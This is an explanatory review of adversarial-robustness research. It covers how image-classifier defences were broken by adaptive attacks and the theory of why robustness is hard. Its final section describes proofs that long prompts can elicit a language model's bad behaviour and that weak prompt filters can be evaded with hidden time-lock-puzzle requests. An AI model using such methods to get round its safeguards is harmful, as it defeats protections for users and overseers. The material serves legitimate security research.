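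On undefended MNIST networks, attacks that used cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger on average than attacks that used the margin loss. Against distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner's new attack succeeded on every image from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 is equivalent to moving every colour value by about 3 levels out of 255. Dividing the logits by 100 again would have made one of the older attacks work on distilled networks. It did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

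### Fooling a detector and a classifier together

Many designers then tried to detect and reject adversarial examples, since classifying them correctly had proved difficult. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. Six did much worse than reported even when the attacker knew nothing about them, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One detector that had caught 99% of simple attacks caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, and it wrongly rejected 28% of normal images.

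An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both it and the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". The logit of the extra class is (D + 1) times the highest ordinary logit, where D is the detector's output, which is positive for images it classifies as adversarial. If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and D is 0.3, the extra class has a logit of 13, so the joint classifier labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.2, the extra class has a logit of only 8, so the image gets an ordinary label. Any attack that makes the joint classifier choose a wrong ordinary label has therefore fooled both networks. Against one MNIST detector this worked every time, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

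One detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and rejected an image if the network's answers varied. It caught 60% of attacks built the same way. Carlini and Wagner then optimised the image against many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. This detector was the best of the ten. On CIFAR-10 it forced attackers to make changes about five times larger, but the changes were still invisible.

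Some detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. One checked for unusual values in the least important principal components, the directions in which natural images hardly vary. On MNIST, those directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits. Standard attacks brighten these pixels slightly, but an attacker can avoid this signal by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector found no difference between real and adversarial images on that dataset.

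### Steps without a usable gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines all nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them scored well because their designs masked the gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Some of the masked gradients were missing or wrong, some varied at random, and some vanished or exploded over a long chain of computation.

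A robust network keeps the boundary between classes far from the image, whereas gradient masking leaves the boundary close and only stops the gradient from pointing towards it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it, because most earlier tests showed only whether it was present.

An attacker can find a useful direction in which to change an image even when a defence rounds its input and so makes the gradient zero. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. The image has two pixels, with values 102 and 98, and the attacker may change each by up to 8 levels. The classifier computes s = 3u − 2v − 80 from the rounded values u and v, and answers "cat" if s is positive. Both pixels round to 100, so s is 20.

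Raising either pixel by 0.1 leaves s at 20, so both slopes are zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

The attacker can instead compute the score with the real rounding, but calculate the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. That stand-in has a slope of 1, so the estimated slopes of the score are 3 and −2. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first pixel and raises the second, 2 levels at a time:

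| Step | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102, 98 | 100, 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 98, 102 | 100, 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 96, 104 | 100, 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 94, 106 | 90, 110 | −30 |

The first three steps change nothing, and the fourth changes the answer just as it uses up the budget. The stand-in gives the right direction because a rounded value follows its input over larger changes. When a pixel rises by 10 levels, its rounded value also rises by 10.

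Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps a defence's non-differentiable step when computing the network's output and replaces it with a differentiable approximation only when computing the gradient. An attack that replaced the step in both places was much weaker against one 2018 defence and useless against another.

The function that stands in for a defence when computing gradients need not be the identity. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The attackers replaced each sudden switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to about 8/255, this attack reduced the defence's accuracy without adversarial training from an apparent 50% to zero.

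PixelDefend uses a generative network to replace each image with a similar but more probable one. The gradient vanishes over this long computation, and PixelDefend's designers thought an attack on the whole system impractical. The attackers computed gradients as if PixelDefend returned the image unchanged, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

A stand-in can also be a poor match. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and its original evaluation attacked it by treating the whole process as the identity. Tramèr and colleagues found that one version barely reconstructed the image, so the identity was a poor approximation. They attacked the k-winners-take-all defence without a stand-in. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the image make the output jump. They estimated the overall slope by averaging gradients from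 20,000 random points around the current image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network was adversarially trained.

### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence gives the attacker a different gradient every time. One of the ICLR defences resized each image by a random amount and put a random border around it. A change that works at one size may fail at the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many random draws r before each step:

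∇ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · [∇f_r1(x) + … + ∇f_rn(x)]

Averaging n independent draws divides the random error by √n, so 40 draws reduce it about sixfold. The paper that introduced the resizing defence had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". The strongest attack it reported left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging reduced accuracy to zero, even when the attackers counted an image as broken only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

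Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's predictions. An attack on it has to average over those random choices as it runs. The defence's designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting images, but each of those attacks had already failed. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

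Randomness in a defence can itself be a weakness. One defence built on generative models misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draws. An attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until the network misclassifies it.

Masking can also appear without random or non-differentiable steps. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks whose only unusual part was a convolutional front end. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read marks on ballots. One standard attack using the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 16% even when it could change every pixel by its full range.

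### Wrong goals, short searches and bugs

Almost no papers on defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the scores of all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. Most of the defences' designers had run adaptive attacks, but those attacks were flawed.

A common fault in the original evaluations was a loss that did not match the attacker's goal. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class, and one version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others, and robust accuracy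 fell from 55% to 37%.

"The Odds are Odd" proposed a defence that rejects images whose logits shift too much under random noise, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It worked against standard attacks because PGD pushes images to abnormally high confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the class boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both patterns by choosing a normal image of another class and altering the attacked image until its logits matched that image's. The defence then caught 17% of attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

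Other attacks stopped too early. A defence that trained several networks to disagree was tested using PGD with ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum permitted change. Starting from the original image, the attack could reach that limit only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps lowered it further to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

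Some defences also seemed robust because of programming errors. One paper's version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Without it, the size of each change to the image depended on the size of the gradient, which ranges from about 1 down to 0.00001 or less, so the attack hardly changed images that the network classified confidently. Another defence combined several networks with error-correcting codes, and its code applied logarithms and exponentials in an order that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations, switching to a margin loss and adding a few restarts reduced its accuracy under attack from 57% to below 5%.

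The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The 2018 figures come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2020 figures from Tramèr and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The budget is about 8/255, except for the networks trained to disagree, where it is 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

| Defence | Re-test | Original attack | New attack | Main fault in the original attack |
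|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | 2018 | 80% | 30% | Poor handling of a step without a gradient |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% | Vanishing gradient |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradient valid only very close to the image |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% | Numerical instability |
| Networks trained to disagree | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few, too small steps |
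| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed attacks |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 2020 | 50% | 32% | No averaging over randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% | Loss did not match the goal |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 2024 | 61.8% | 10.9% | Masking and randomness |

### AutoAttack and later re-tests

Hand-made attacks take a long time to develop, so they cover few defences. The broadest re-test used AutoAttack, the fixed suite of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applied it to more than 50 networks from 35 defences, without adapting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 points, according to *Auto-ART*.

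Hand-made attacks can be stronger than AutoAttack. AutoAttack's designers tested it on four of the same defences as Tramèr and colleagues. On two of them, it only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot attack most detectors without changes. The gap between AutoAttack and hand-made attacks was large for "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence proposed in 2024.

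That defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, feeds them through a network together, and takes predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions and uses the third-highest score for each class, so that one or two fooled layers cannot determine the answer. When the defence's designers started from a blank image and optimised it so that the network would classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. This was unusually persuasive evidence for the defence, because robust networks often behave this way.

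The attackers started with 500-step PGD, which lowered accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack. Next they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and ran the resulting images through the real defence. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness brought it to 27.5%, and a margin loss, more random draws and other small adjustments brought it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but that cannot explain a 50-point fall.

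The attackers' first version ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's allowed change from the previous attack's result, so the total change to an image could be many times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. The attackers corrected their results and began saving the altered images so that a separate program could check them against the original defence.

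More recent re-tests have found familiar faults in new kinds of defence. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack with it. *Auto-ART* describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025) in which the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed once the attack computed the gradients correctly and took enough samples of the defence's randomness, even when the defence used a majority vote over several runs. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) targets networks with extra "dummy" classes, which can absorb attacks designed only to move the prediction away from the correct class.

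*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) examined defences that try to correct attacked images while a vision-language model, which links pictures to text, classifies them. As the correction grew stronger, reported robust accuracy rose to 85.3%, above the model's 66.5% accuracy on unaltered images, and it peaked under the strongest attack. Neither result should be possible. Information about the correct labels had leaked into the test, and the defences received credit for images that the model had misclassified before any attack. The leak probably came from the attack, which uses the correct label to push the image away from that label, so reversing the push can reveal the label. One defence's scores were inflated even at its published settings.

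### Warning signs and why designers missed them

Many of these failures left visible signs in the original papers. Re-testers look for results such as these:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD, or a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
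- An adaptive attack does no better than an attack that ignores the defence.

The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under white-box attacks but only 67% on images made to fool a different network, which is a sign of gradient masking. The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The designers had read their graph of these results as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

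A more direct check is to test the attack itself, by retraining the network's last layer so that every image has a known adversarial example nearby and checking whether the attack finds them. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" found them only 60% of the time.

Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They therefore advise designers to report mainly on attacks built for their specific defence, and to keep those attacks simple enough that failures are easy to diagnose. The loss should rise only when the attack gets closer to its goal, and the search should run until more steps stop helping. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner also ask designers to report the share of normal images rejected, because a high detection rate means little if the detector also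 rejects many normal images.

The earlier advice was public, but papers that broke defences usually presented only the final attack, not how the attackers found it. Designers then copied attacks that had broken other defences, which is one reason so many "adaptive" tests failed. The amount of computation required was also an obstacle for some tests. Adversarially training one version of ME-Net would have taken about ten years of processor time.

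Incentives probably matter as well. Designers who break their own defence usually have nothing left to publish, so they have little reason to try more attacks after the first few fail. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defences when they tried hard, yet kept publishing ones "broken by undergrads".

### Defences that kept their scores

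Adversarial training has mostly survived re-testing. Two of the nine ICLR defences did not rely on masking, and both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the attackers could not refute its designers' claims. The other network, trained on attacks taken from a previous network, kept 15% accuracy at about half the attack budget, where its designers had claimed 16%. Both teams had originally tested their networks with strong attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still described adversarial training as robust in practice.

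Its scores can still be somewhat too high. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that TRADES, a popular variant, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

Adding another defence to adversarial training often made the network less robust. With thermometer encoding added, accuracy under the new attack was 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. With ME-Net added, accuracy was 32%, while the same architecture reaches over 40% without it. In both cases the extra step weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks.

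Re-testers also choose their targets, so "thirteen out of thirteen" is not a failure rate for all defences. Tramèr and colleagues picked papers from leading conferences that illustrated different ideas, and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported results for every defence they selected. The ICLR study is less open to this objection because it covered every paper at the conference that met its criteria. But researchers who try and fail to break a defence may never report the attempt, which would make defences look weaker in the published record than they are.

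The idea behind a broken defence can still have some value. The ordinary version of ME-Net's accuracy under attack fell from 35% to 15%, but its underlying classifier kept about 10% even without the image reconstruction, whereas an ordinary network keeps none. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier slightly more robust, and Tramèr and colleagues could not explain why.

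## Why robustness is hard: mathematical results and tests of them

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for why so many defences have been broken: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Theorists have proved that each of the first three is true for some specially constructed task. These proofs all rely on assumptions about the data, several of which probably don't hold for real images.

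Proving that an adversarial example exists also does not prove that an attacker can find it quickly. Finding the misclassified input nearest to a given input is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. PGD nevertheless finds adversarial examples for ordinary image networks within a few dozen steps. The geometric theorems do not predict this experimental result.

### Small error regions in high dimensions

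Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. They drew random points from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere each point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere, so that every altered point still belonged to its original class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

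Gilmer and colleagues proved that even a tiny error region must lie close to most points. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a ball encloses a given volume with the least surface. Among all regions that cover a given share of the sphere, the one furthest from everything else on average is a cap, the part cut off by a flat plane. So it is enough to work out how far away a cap is.

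In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. If a classifier's errors fill a cap covering 1% of the sphere, the cap contains the points whose first coordinate is above about 0.10 (2.33 standard deviations). A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it has to move only about 0.10 to reach the cap. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only doubles that distance to about 0.21 (4.75 standard deviations).

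The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. It does not apply to a perfect classifier, which is easy to build for this task because a point's distance from the centre determines its class. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is nearly perfect on the spheres, even under attack. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it still made no errors in random tests, but the ellipsoid was wrong along more than 300 of its 500 axes. These mistakes cancel out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point along one bad axis.

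The theory fits handwritten digits much less well. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST images and lay 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors to be about five times farther away at a similar error rate, so that geometry cannot be what makes this network fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

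### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images. Among images drawn from that class, the share that the classifier either gets wrong or labels differently after an ℓ2 change of at most ε is at least

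1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, where images spread evenly over the whole space would have a density of 1. The proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality. Since the images outside the class fill at least half the space, the images within ε of them fill nearly all of it.

If U is 1 and ε is 1, at least 99.97% of images are vulnerable. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so this holds even for images with 3,072 values, where two random images are typically about 23 apart. The guarantee is much weaker for realistic values of U. If the images of a class use only half the range of each of the 3,072 values and cover that region evenly, U is 2^3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. Real images are probably much more concentrated than this example assumes,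 because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

Shafahi and colleagues made the same point with an experiment. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction, but ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew. The added vulnerability therefore came from how the ordinary networks were trained, not from the extra dimensions. They also compared the enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes too and almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers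 U. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on properties of real images that nobody can measure exactly.

Another geometric explanation starts from the opposite assumption, that real images occupy a low-dimensional part of the input space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) pointed out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that many directions then lead away from the data, into regions where training does little to determine the network's output.

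Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of that empty space networks assign to each class. They started from random noise, changed it until a network was 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the estimate was lower for the more robust ones, down to about 250. In the most robust networks, a few classes produced recognisable horses and dogs instead of noise.

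The correlation is clear, but it does not prove that high dimension causes the fragility. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search barely changes the noise, so the resulting images vary in nearly as many dimensions as the noise does. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easy the network is to attack.

### How much data robustness needs

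Even when a robust classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes of points in d dimensions. The classes have means θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d, and every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). Without an attack, one example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. Against an ℓ∞ attack with a fixed budget ε, learning requires at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, and on the order of ε²√d is sufficient. Below the lower limit, no learning method does appreciably better than guessing under attack.

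A case with 10,000 dimensions shows where the difference comes from. Let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. The learner sees one example from the first class and uses it as the weights of a linear classifier. A new example from that class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the sign is almost always right. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, about 20,000, and nearly every answer flips. Most of each weight is noise, which largely cancels on ordinary examples, but the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging ten training examples reduces the noise in the weights to about 1.6. The same attack then lowers the score by only 7,500, and more than 99% of answers stay correct.

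The proof of the lower limit covers every learning method, including those with unlimited computing power. The training data gives the learner a best estimate of θ. The attacker subtracts that estimate from examples of the first class and adds it to examples of the second. Given only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution. When examples are few, the estimate is small in every coordinate, so the shift fits within the attacker's budget. The attack also takes little computation, because one fixed shift works on every example.

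The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied points where each coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

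Their other experiments agreed with the theory. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, then showed that much of the extra data does not need labels. Robust error consists of wrong answers and answers that change under attack, and the second part can be measured without labels. The later gains from extra and synthetic images on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. However, more data may not close the gap on every task. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the difference in accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

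A shortage of data can explain only part of the problem. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can usually find one from relatively few examples. The learner tests every candidate classifier against the data, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

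Testing every candidate could take longer than the age of the universe, so the next question is whether a faster method must exist. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task for which none does, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The two classes are:

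- a 0 followed by a string from the generator;
- a 1 followed by a truly random string.

An ordinary classifier reads only the first digit and is always right. If an attacker sets that one digit to 0, the classifier has to tell the generator's strings from random ones. The generator has a secret trapdoor that makes this easy, so a fast robust classifier exists. But no fast learner can find the trapdoor from examples, because that would break the generator.

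Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the fast robust classifier in this task withstands only a few changed digits. They fixed this by adding error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly so that it can be recovered after damage. Their version has a fast classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of all digits, yet no fast learner can find any useful robust classifier. They also constructed tasks in which robust classifiers exist but are all slow.

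Degwekar and colleagues argue that images are probably not like this, because they also proved a converse. Any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, can be used as a building block for encryption, and it would be very surprising if a set of cat and dog photographs could be used that way. They tentatively conclude that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also a fast way to learn it. But the converse requires a task to be hard to learn in a demanding sense, where one efficient attacker defeats every learner, so tasks that are hard in a weaker sense could still be common.

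### How large a smooth network must be

A robust classifier's output should not change sharply when its input changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the function, measures this sensitivity. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level must have L of at least about √(nd/p). A model needs roughly n parameters to fit the data, but about n × d to fit them smoothly.

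The proof starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Any fixed smooth function therefore has only a tiny chance, about exp(−nd/L²), of matching n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to match the labels, e^p must be at least about exp(nd/L²), so p must be at least about nd/L².

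For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. But the relevant d is probably the much smaller number of ways real images vary, and estimates of it are rough. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke expected robust networks to need 1 million to 10 million parameters, while experiments had found that they need between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, they suggested 10 billion to 100 billion, about a hundred times the size of the robust networks of the time. They called this comparison highly speculative.

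Size is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. In the scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, most of the remaining loss did not shrink with size. The proof that size is necessary assumes isoperimetry, which here means that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples alone may be enough.

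### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually lose some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which any classifier must lose some clean accuracy to become robust. Each example has one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many features that are each weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum then predicts the label correctly about 99.9% of the time.

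An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift the weak features' averages from +0.03 to −0.03, making them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features in most of the cases where they disagree with the strong one, and the attack makes them disagree in 95% of examples. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a classifier's robust accuracy is at most (0.95/0.05) × 1%, or 19%.

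The argument works because the attack makes the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens with real images by measuring the distance between the closest pairs from different classes. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differed by more than 50 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8 levels therefore cannot make two such images identical. This means that some function labels all of these images correctly and keeps the same labels under any attack within that limit. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

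Their measurements rule out a forced trade-off on the images they examined, but do not provide a way to learn the function or label new images. Some images between two photographs also have no clear label. The attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' network made some test images unrecognisable, so a small loss of robust accuracy is unavoidable at this budget.

### Fragile features that carry real information

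The weak features in that artificial task have a counterpart in real images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, demonstrated this with an unusual training set:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training image slightly so that the network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class.
3. They relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the result was a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
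4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified about 63% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image was labeled as the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible objects would get every test image wrong. Accuracy was still about 44%. The small changes must have contained patterns that help identify cats in ordinary photographs, although people do not notice them.

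This helps explain why one attack often fools several networks, because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. It also explains why ordinary training does not remove the weakness, since a network that ignored these patterns would be less accurate on its training task. But the experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that add or remove these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which do neither.

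### Detecting attacks and the example of human vision

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) proves that rejecting attacked images is nearly as hard as labelling them correctly, if computing time is unlimited. The proof starts with a system that either labels an image correctly or rejects it, for every change of up to 8 levels, and never rejects the unaltered image. It turns this system into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to 4 levels. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image. The search must succeed, because the original image is within range and the system accepts it. Any accepted image the search finds is within 8 levels of the original, so its label is correct.

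The search is far too slow to use, so fast detection could still be easier than fast classification. The proof is most useful as a check on published results. Tramèr found that if the detectors he examined worked as reported, most would imply classifiers far more robust than any known, which was a reason to doubt the results even before anyone designed an attack.

Human vision is the main reason to doubt that robust recognition is impossible. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn treat it as evidence that a robust classifier exists, because people make few errors and small changes rarely seem to mislead them. Schmidt and colleagues add that a bound covering every classifier also covers people, so it cannot explain why networks fail where people succeed. But nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain to search for the image most likely to fool that person. People therefore show only that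 vision can withstand attacks designed for machines, not that it is robust to every small change.

### Language models: behaviour that a prompt can bring out

Text needs different mathematics because a user can write a prompt of almost any length. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with a small weight α on the latter. As the model processes a prompt, the weights shift towards whichever writer was more likely to have produced the text. The paper proves that if the two writers differ enough, then for any α above zero, some prompt makes the bad behaviour almost certain.

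For example, suppose α is one in a million and the bad writer is twice as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of the prompt. Each sentence then doubles the odds that the bad writer is the source, so the odds are about even after twenty sentences, and the probability reaches 99.9% after thirty. If α were a thousand times smaller, reaching the same probability would take only ten more sentences. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore gives limited protection against long prompts.

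The theorem assumes that each new sentence adds evidence for the bad writer, and that a real model updates roughly this way. It proves that a prompt exists, but not that an attacker can write it. The proof builds the prompt from the bad writer's text, which an attacker would have to find or imitate.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and screen its prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this cannot work for every model if the filter is much faster than the model it protects. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that go into writing an innocent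 prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

Here the attacker needs only about as much time as an innocent user, but the model must look for such puzzles and obey what they contain. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, and defend the result by noting that several artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography later led to real break-ins. They also proved that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even when it runs for longer than the model, but only for a specially constructed model and a specially constructed definition of harm.

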